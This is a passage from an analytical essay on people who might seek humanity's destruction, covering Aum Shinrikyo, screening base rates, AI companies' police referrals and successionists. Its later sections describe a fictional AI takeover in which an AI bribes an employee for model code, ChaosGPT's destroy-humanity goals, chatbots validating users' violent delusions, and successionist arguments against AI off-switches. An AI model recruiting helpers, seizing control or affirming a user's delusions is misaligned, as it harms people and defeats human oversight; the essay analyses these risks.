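Japanese police had grounds to investigate Aum more than five years before the subway attack. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping members' families, disappeared from his home in Yokohama with his wife and baby son. Members of the sect had murdered all three, and one of the killers had dropped an Aum badge in the flat. A few months later, a defector anonymously sent the police a map showing where the child's body was. Officers searched the area but found nothing, and they did not recover the bodies until September 1995.

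In June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time. The police focused on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had raised the alarm and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. In July, people living near one of Aum's compounds complained of fumes. By November, tests had found traces of a sarin by-product in the soil there, which a national newspaper reported on 1 January 1995. Aum disguised its sarin plant, and the police still did not raid it.

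Police finally planned a raid on Aum Shinrikyo for 22 March 1995, after members of the sect abducted a man in Tokyo on 28 February. Aum learned of the plan and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March.

The delay had several causes. The crimes took place in different prefectures, each with its own police force, and no force had all the evidence. Aum was a legally registered religion, and the police were wary of appearing to persecute one. Making sarin was not a specific offence in Japan until April 1995. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee found that American intelligence had paid the sect almost no attention, although it had an office in New York and bought equipment in the United States.

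The police didn't need to understand Asahara's prophecies to investigate a missing family or chemical traces in the soil. Their failure is therefore a better argument for sharing evidence between police forces, and for investigating a religious group's suspected crimes as they would anyone else's, than for monitoring apocalyptic groups, though people often cite it as a reason to do so.

### The base-rate problem

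Suppose a country of 100 million people contains ten omnicidal actors. The government screens everyone with a test that catches 99% of omnicidal actors and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The test will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 100,000 other people. Only about one in 10,000 flagged people would therefore be omnicidal.

If investigators spent 20 hours on each flagged person, they would need two million hours, or a year's work for more than 1,000 people. For even half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

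Repeating the screening with different tests would help a great deal if their errors were independent:

| Tests failed | Omnicidal actors remaining | Other people remaining | Chance that a person still flagged is omnicidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Three | 9.7 | 0.1 | 99% |

In practice, successive tests would make some of the same errors. A teenager who tries to shock people by posting about wanting humanity dead might be flagged by software, then by an analyst who reads the posts, and then by a psychologist who reads the analyst's report. A further test helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether the person has bought anything dangerous.

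All these figures assume an optimistic level of accuracy for the test. No such test exists, and researchers couldn't check that one caught 99% of omnicidal actors without a large group of known ones to try it on.

### Intelligence units and insider screening

Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend that states give someone in their police or intelligence services the specific job of looking for existential terrorists. This could be a separate unit or an extra duty for specialists in mass-casualty terrorism, since the threat is too rare to occupy many people full time. They would monitor three kinds of organisation:

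- terrorist groups that openly want to cause existential harm
- factions with that aim inside terrorist groups that mostly don't share it
- organisations with active apocalyptic beliefs that have not engaged in terrorism

They would also share information with other governments, even hostile ones, because no state wants humanity destroyed. This could be useful against groups like Aum, which had thousands of followers in Russia and land in Australia.

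Monitoring peaceful believers is much harder to defend than monitoring groups that are already violent, which is ordinary counterterrorism. Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledge that it could violate rights to religion and free speech in open societies. It may also work badly, because Meggitt's evidence suggests that apocalyptic belief is a poor predictor of violence. A sect that knows the police are watching it because of its theology may become more secretive, and its members may be less willing to report a real crime. It would be fairer to wait for some sign of preparation, such as an attempt to obtain a weapon. Police would sometimes act later under this rule, but it would have let them act early enough in Aum's case.

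Kallenborn and Ackerman also suggest looking for "extreme misanthropy" among staff who work on critical safety measures, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Screening insiders is more practical than screening the public because there are fewer insiders. In a workforce of 10,000, the imaginary test would produce only about ten false alarms. But each alarm would be more reliable only if omnicidal people were more common in that workforce than elsewhere. If they had sought out the job and were 100 times as common there, about one in 100 flagged employees would be omnicidal.

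That might justify a confidential interview or a second person in the laboratory, but not dismissal. Harsh consequences would also encourage people to hide their problems, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. A rule that nobody may perform a critical task alone avoids this difficulty because it applies to everyone and doesn't require identifying the dangerous person.

### Mass surveillance

Bostrom considers a far more drastic measure in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that if technology ever made mass destruction easy, stopping every attacker might require constant surveillance of everyone. He imagines each person wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious activity. Bostrom presents the system as something a vulnerable world might need, but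 warns that it could be misused.

This would somewhat reduce the base-rate problem, because the watchers would look for people making a weapon, and far fewer people do that than talk about wanting everyone dead. But with billions of people under observation every day, even a tiny error rate would produce a huge number of false alarms.

In a 2018 book chapter, *Superintelligence and the Future of Governance*, Torres doubted that states could solve the problem by watching their citizens more closely, because the spread of dangerous technologies would weaken the states themselves. The chapter instead proposed a world government run by a friendly superintelligence, which would concentrate even more power. In a 2021 essay for *Aeon*, Torres cited Bostrom's surveillance proposal as an example of what can follow from longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority.

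The main objection is that surveillance could cause an existential catastrophe of another kind, because a world government that could watch everyone would be very hard to overthrow. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two ways this might happen. A government might introduce universal surveillance out of real concern for security, and authoritarians might later take over the system. Or would-be tyrants might use an attack as a pretext for removing freedoms, as the Nazis used the Reichstag fire.

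In the invented example above, small groups had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing extinction. If extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, surveillance that removed this risk would still do more expected harm than good if it created a greater than 1 in 20,000 chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who thought extinction ten times worse could accept a chance of tyranny of up to 1 in 2,000. Since Kallenborn and Ackerman consider the present risk from terrorists extremely low, universal surveillance seems hard to justify today. They also worry that states might use the threat as cover for brutality, or come to believe that saving humanity justifies torture or genocide.

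### AI companies

People with violent thoughts now also confide in chatbots, so AI companies sometimes see warning signs before anyone else. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag possible violations of the company's rules, including those on violence and weapons. Trained staff then read the conversations in context, and the most serious cases get a fuller investigation. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

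The clearest known case of a flagged user who later attacked is the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the user for describing scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*. The leaders decided the case fell below their threshold for alerting the police, but banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide.

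O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning in the account in June. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would report the account if it discovered it now.

A report might not have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the attacker (Mother Jones, *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence*, 2026). Lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

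Other cases show how hard it can be to decide whether to report a user. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since. His conversations sound at least as alarming as what is publicly known about the Tumbler Ridge conversations, and the choice seems obvious only when one knows which user went on to kill.

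A report to the authorities can also lead to prosecution. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described plans to abduct and murder his former girlfriend, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, which cites the German newspaper *Bild*. In other cases there may be no time to act on a report. *Mother Jones* reports evidence that the alleged gunman at Florida State University in April 2025 got tactical advice from ChatGPT during the attack.

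OpenAI used to make about 15 to 30 law enforcement referrals a year, according to Mint, but it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), at least 25 times the earlier rate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the figure. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's decisions have improved or it has lowered its threshold for making referrals, because they don't know how many of the people it referred were dangerous or how many dangerous people it missed.

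Reporting people who pose no threat can do harm. OpenAI has argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Users who fear such a visit may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a system that could direct them to help.

Critics disagree about what the law should require. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, while Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, wants companies to be more open about their practices instead. The South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026) warns that lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could discourage monitoring, because a company that looks for dangerous conversations may be more liable for what follows than one that never looks. He recommends that companies decide in advance who chooses how to handle such conversations and on what criteria,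 and keep records that nobody can alter.

OpenAI designed its threshold for threats like shootings. A plan to end humanity would probably take years, so for most of that time it would not be imminent, and few reviewers would find it credible. The company's rules against weapons development may be more useful, because they apply to what a user is trying to make, no matter how far off the attack is.

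### Is it dangerous to publish on this subject?

Torres raised this question in *Agential Risks and Information Hazards: An unavoidable but dangerous topic?* (2018). In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom uses that term for risks that arise when people spread true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Work on agential risk could do this in several ways. It might draw attention to a weapon. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily they could be made. It might also supply a motive. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's scheme, includes "ideological hazards", in which an idea becomes harmful by interacting with other ideas. For example, someone who already believed that only suffering matters might read the world destruction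 argument and accept its conclusion. Detailed accounts of past attackers can also encourage imitators by giving the attackers the fame some wanted.

OpenAI has acted on a similar concern. Constantin reports that the company is limiting what ChatGPT says about earlier massacres and their perpetrators, whatever a user's reason for asking. The rule will also inconvenience researchers and journalists, and much of the information will remain available elsewhere.

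Secrecy has drawbacks too. The friends and relatives who most often hear about a plan are more likely to report it if they know that such talk sometimes precedes violence. Researchers also can't correct an exaggerated fear without discussing it. Ackerman told Stone that studying the most extreme scenarios helps analysts judge how likely less extreme terrorism is. He also said that it is worth preparing for the threat, though he wouldn't lose sleep over it at the moment.

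Torres evidently thought the subject was worth discussing, and published a reassessment of it in 2023. Publishing seems right for research on motives, most of which describes beliefs that their supporters already advertise. There is more reason for caution when researchers match motives to weapons, as Torres has done. Torres's suggestions are too general to help anyone build a weapon, but a more detailed version could help an attacker as much as the police, which would be a good reason not to publish it.

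## Which of these people might side with an AI hostile to humanity?

Probably few of them would side with a hostile AI, meaning one whose goals would lead it to disempower or kill humanity. A lone attacker who hates everyone and doesn't care what comes afterwards might. Most of the other types want something for the world after the catastrophe, such as a new age or a recovered wilderness, and a hostile AI would have no reason to provide it. Successionists, who would welcome machines replacing humanity, are more sympathetic to such an AI, but most of them set conditions that it would probably fail to meet.

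### Knowing and unknowing help

An AI that needed human help could get it from people who did not share its goal. It could lie about what a task was for, pay someone who preferred not to ask, or frighten someone into agreeing. Knowing cooperation is a narrower category, limited to people who understand that the AI would disempower or kill humanity and help anyway.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes an imagined takeover in which an AI that runs a social media service tries to become more capable. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an impressionable employee of an AI company, and the robot persuades the employee to hand over the code of a more advanced system. The employee wants the money and fears what might happen if they refuse. They know they are stealing, but nothing in the story suggests that they want humanity to lose control.

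The two AI systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few per cent but less than half of humanity accepts them as a government. A war follows, and the AIs' human supporters win it. These people know they are serving machines that have seized power, but they would rather join a rising power than oppose it. Eventually the AIs no longer need people to run the economy, and they use the survivors as raw material.

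The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that anyone would behave this way. But it describes a group that the lists of omnicidal actors leave out, people who would help a hostile AI because they expected to live comfortably under it. None of them would press a doomsday button, and in Torres's terms they would contribute to extinction by error. There could easily be more of them than people who want everyone dead.

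It also matters whether the person or the AI had a plan first. Kallenborn and Ackerman mostly consider people who would use an AI for their own ends, such as a terrorist who builds a superintelligence and ignores all the research on making one safe. Nobody would have to recruit such a person, or someone who sabotages an AI's safeguards. It is harder to say who would work for an AI that already had its own plan.

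### Four conditions for knowing cooperation

A person would probably have to meet four conditions to help such an AI knowingly:

1. **Their goals overlap.** The AI's success would give the person what they want, or most of it. The two can have different reasons. An AI might want people out of the way only because they could switch it off.
2. **They will serve another agent's plan.** Someone who wants to be remembered as the destroyer of the world may not want to be an assistant.
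3. **They trust the AI.** They must believe that it will do what it says, including after it has stopped needing them.
4. **The AI can reach them.** It has to find them and make its offer without giving itself away.

Omnicidal actors are so rare that an AI, like the police, would have trouble finding them. If an AI openly asked 1,000 people to help, and each had only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. It would do better to wait for people to reveal themselves. Some people already confide violent thoughts to chatbots, although companies monitor those conversations.

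An invented example shows how quickly the conditions reduce the number of candidates. Suppose 80 people in the world want everyone dead. Half of them would get what they want if the AI succeeded, a fifth of those would follow its plan, half of those would trust it, and the AI could reach a tenth of those who remain. It could then expect 0.4 helpers. If it instead advertised an odd job to 100,000 people, and 1% took it without asking what it was for, the AI would have 1,000 helpers.

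The first figure could be much too low if the conditions often occur together. For example, someone who hates other people may spend most of the day talking to machines, and so may trust an AI and be easy for it to reach. But the gap between the two figures is large enough that a hostile AI would probably have little use for omnicidal people unless it needed something only a willing accomplice would do.

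### Comparing the types

The entries in this table are inferences from each type's known beliefs, and no study has tested them.

| Type | Do their goals overlap? | Would they serve its plan? | Would they trust it? | Could it reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic groups | Partly, since they want destruction but usually expect to survive it | Yes if they see it as God's instrument, no if they see it as a rival | Mostly if their leader does | With difficulty, because leaders often control contact with outsiders |
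| Radical environmentalists | Rarely, since machines also need mines, power and land | Unlikely, except as a brief alliance | Rarely, because most distrust technology | Less easily than most, since some avoid computers |
| Suffering-focused idealists | Only if the AI would leave no suffering behind | Possibly, if they were sure of the result | Rarely, because it might create minds that suffer | Easily, since many meet online |
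| Lone attackers | Yes for those who hate everyone, no for those with particular enemies | Possibly, but not reliably | Some might, especially if isolated or deluded | Easily, if they confide in chatbots |
| Successionists | Only if they consider the AI a worthy heir | Some might, since they think AIs should eventually lead | More readily than most people | Easily, since some work in the AI industry |

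Apocalyptic believers are hard to predict because their response would depend on how they interpreted the AI. Torres pointed out in 2016 that a superintelligent machine could coherently believe that God wants it to purify the Earth of humanity. A sect might see such a machine as fulfilling its own prophecy. But a leader like Asahara, who cast himself as a new Christ, would have reason to fear it, since followers who could consult a godlike machine might not need a guru. A group like Heaven's Gate, whose members expected superior beings from space to rescue them, may be more likely to side with it. They already trusted intelligences that weren't human, though they had no wish to hurt anyone.

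A hostile AI would give radical environmentalists little of what they want. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a machine economy covers farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure, and in the takeover story the AIs harvest the whole biosphere for materials. Someone who wanted humans gone for the sake of other species would have replaced them with something that also destroys those species. Recent violence connected with AI has also opposed it. In the introduction to an interview, Qureshi (2026) mentions a petrol bomb thrown at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and shots fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

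Whether suffering-focused idealists would side with a hostile AI depends on what it would do after humans are gone. Torres imagines a superintelligence that eliminates human sadness by killing all humans. A strict negative utilitarian might approve of ending human suffering, but wild animals would still suffer, and an AI that spread through space might create new minds that could suffer to do its work. Such a person would ideally want an AI that ended all sentient life and then switched itself off, but they would not live to confirm that it had.

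Lone attackers would demand the least from a hostile AI. Even a wish for an audience might not stop them from siding with it, since an AI that outlived humanity could in principle keep a record of what they had done. But they would be poor accomplices. Harris changed his mind from one page of his journal to the next about whom to spare, and Heemeyer's anger was mostly at a few people in one small town. An AI could perhaps get someone like them to commit a single violent act, but not to work steadily for years.

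### Successionists

Torres's 2016 and 2018 lists have no category for people who want machines to replace humanity, although the idea is older than both. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children". In *Robot* (1999), he argued that people should give them every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute, and he thought humans could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first.

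The computer scientist Hugo de Garis was much gloomier. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he used the name "Cosmists" for people who want to build godlike machines even if the machines might wipe out humanity. He called their opponents "Terrans" and expected the two sides to fight a war that would kill billions of people. In his forecast, humans start killing each other over whether to build the machines, before any machine has turned on them.

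The best-known successionist today is probably Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he gave a four-step argument:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
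3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed present-day humans. Patel accepted all four steps. The last step is the most doubtful, because the cleverest people have seldom been the most powerful. However, the gap between a superintelligence and a human might be much wider than any gap between humans.

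Sutton acknowledges that inevitable changes can still be bad, but he encourages people to think positively about this one, partly because he thinks humanity's record so far is poor. Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting one. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people".

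That condition is hard to reconcile with another of Sutton's remarks. For a *Wall Street Journal* essay, David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." Hardly anyone would volunteer to be wiped out. He may have meant that the result could be acceptable even if the method was not, but the extracts don't make this clear.

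Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, sets a higher standard. He wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", meaning a posthuman intelligence that is cleverer, more capable and harder to destroy than all of us put together, and that matters more morally. He doesn't expect people to have much say in what happens. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes him as hoping only for "a nice way of bowing out".

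Others attach different conditions, or none. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that people should eventually choose to have artificial children instead of natural ones, because the same resources could give artificial creatures better lives. This would end humanity without killing anyone. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly predicted at a party in 2015 that digital minds would almost certainly produce a good outcome if people left them free. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wants the fastest possible progress in AI and has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

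Successionism also has milder versions. In the forum debate *Alignment and succession*, one commenter imagines an engineered forest whose wolves and bears never attack people. The commenter would happily see it replace many poorer forests, but not all of them, because variety also has value. A successionist who reasoned this way could want machines to have most of the universe while leaving humanity a place in it.

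### Are successionists pro-extinctionist?

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. According to Torres, successionists care only about avoiding final extinction. Many of them also count posthuman machines as part of "humanity", so they can say they oppose human extinction while hoping that every member of *Homo sapiens* will disappear.

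The distinction is useful, and Torres is right that the second use of "humanity" can mislead people. It also shows how successionists differ from the older types. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists want no more creatures like us, whereas successionists want a new species to replace us.

The same distinction implies that a successionist should not press the button in the doomsday-button test, at least for now. If everyone died today, no machine could carry on alone, so the extinction would be final, which is the outcome successionists most want to avoid. A successionist would have a reason to press the button only if a successor could survive without people and humans were in its way.

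Torres's label also covers people with very different intentions. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, as saying he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. But Yudkowsky is also one of the most prominent campaigners against building superintelligence, because he expects it to kill everyone and create nothing of value. His answer to an extreme hypothetical reveals something about his values, but he would be among the last people to help a hostile AI.

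It is unclear how many successionists there are. Torres considers pro-extinctionism close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who hears such views from AI researchers, told Price that the believers are few but hold very influential positions. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel reports on a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Attendance is weak evidence of belief, since one of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. But Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed.

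### Welcoming a successor and helping a hostile AI

An AI that took over the world could count as hostile and still be, in Faggella's sense, worthy. Faggella describes a worthy successor as something people would gladly prefer to have in control of the government, and an AI that seized control against people's will would be disempowering them however admirable it was. Successionists could therefore face three situations:

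- Humanity freely hands power to an AI that most people consider better than themselves. Nearly all successionists would welcome this, and the AI would not be hostile.
- An AI with great moral value takes power by force. Sutton's wish for voluntary change counts against helping it, though his remark to Price suggests he might accept the result. Faggella's definition doesn't settle the matter.
- An AI with worthless goals, such as making paperclips, takes power by force. None of the successionists quoted here has said they would help it, and most of their arguments are reasons to resist it.

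Nobody knows how to tell the second kind of AI from the third. An AI with worthless goals could claim to have a rich inner life and noble aims, and a successionist would be more willing than most people to believe it. Someone who helped it for this reason would be a deceived helper rather than a knowing one, even if they fully understood that humanity would lose power.

Successionists could also help a hostile AI indirectly, by opposing the controls that might stop it. Sutton told Price that wanting to be able to turn AIs off is like wanting a button that turns off a badly behaved child. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at the University of Toronto that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise. These arguments are about what AIs deserve, and someone who rejects succession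 could agree with the point about slavery. But if an AI's developers accepted them before knowing its goals, a dangerous system would face fewer restraints.

Successionists are unusual among the types discussed here because some already work on advanced AI, whereas a sect or a lone attacker would first have to get access to it. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who worry about a radicalised computer scientist, assume that radicals would have to infiltrate the industry or win over someone inside it, but a successionist could join openly and rise to a senior position. There is no sign that any successionist has used such a job to help an AI escape control.

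### Can AI persuade people to help it?

AI systems can be persuasive. A chatbot can tailor its arguments to one person and keep making them for as long as that person will listen. Talking someone into helping to end humanity would still be far harder than tricking them into sending money or running an errand.

In some cases a chatbot has encouraged a person who was already dangerous. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. He believed that Sarai was an angel and that they would be together after his death. In 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years in custody.

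In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut. He had spent months discussing his suspicions with ChatGPT, which repeatedly assured him he wasn't mad and agreed that his mother might be plotting against him.

Both men approached a chatbot themselves and trusted it with beliefs that most people would have challenged. Chail thought of Sarai as an angel, which makes it easier to imagine a believer taking an AI for a messenger of God. But there is no evidence that either chatbot wanted anyone dead. Each echoed delusions or plans that it should have questioned, so neither man was serving an AI's plan.

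An AI agent, which can act on its own as well as answer questions, might pressure people into helping it. Someone who gave in would be a reluctant helper and need not share any of the agent's aims.

### Has anyone knowingly helped a hostile AI?

The literature on agential risk relies on imagined cases and offers no real example of a person who knowingly served a hostile AI's own plan. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman put the immediate risk from superintelligence at zero because nobody had built one. People could still have willingly helped less capable systems since then. Such help might never become public, and nobody seems to have looked for it systematically, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

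The closest case may be ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a program that let OpenAI's language models set themselves tasks and carry them out in a loop, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. The agent did no known harm, but it looked up powerful nuclear weapons on the web, posted about its plans on Twitter and tried to enlist another AI agent, which declined.

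The user knowingly set an AI to work against humanity, but ChaosGPT's aims came entirely from the user. It was probably a stunt, since the user published videos of it. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so ChaosGPT's failure doesn't show what a similar agent could do now. The episode does show that somebody may give an AI an openly hostile goal as a joke, so such an AI doesn't have to arise by accident or recruit a fanatic.
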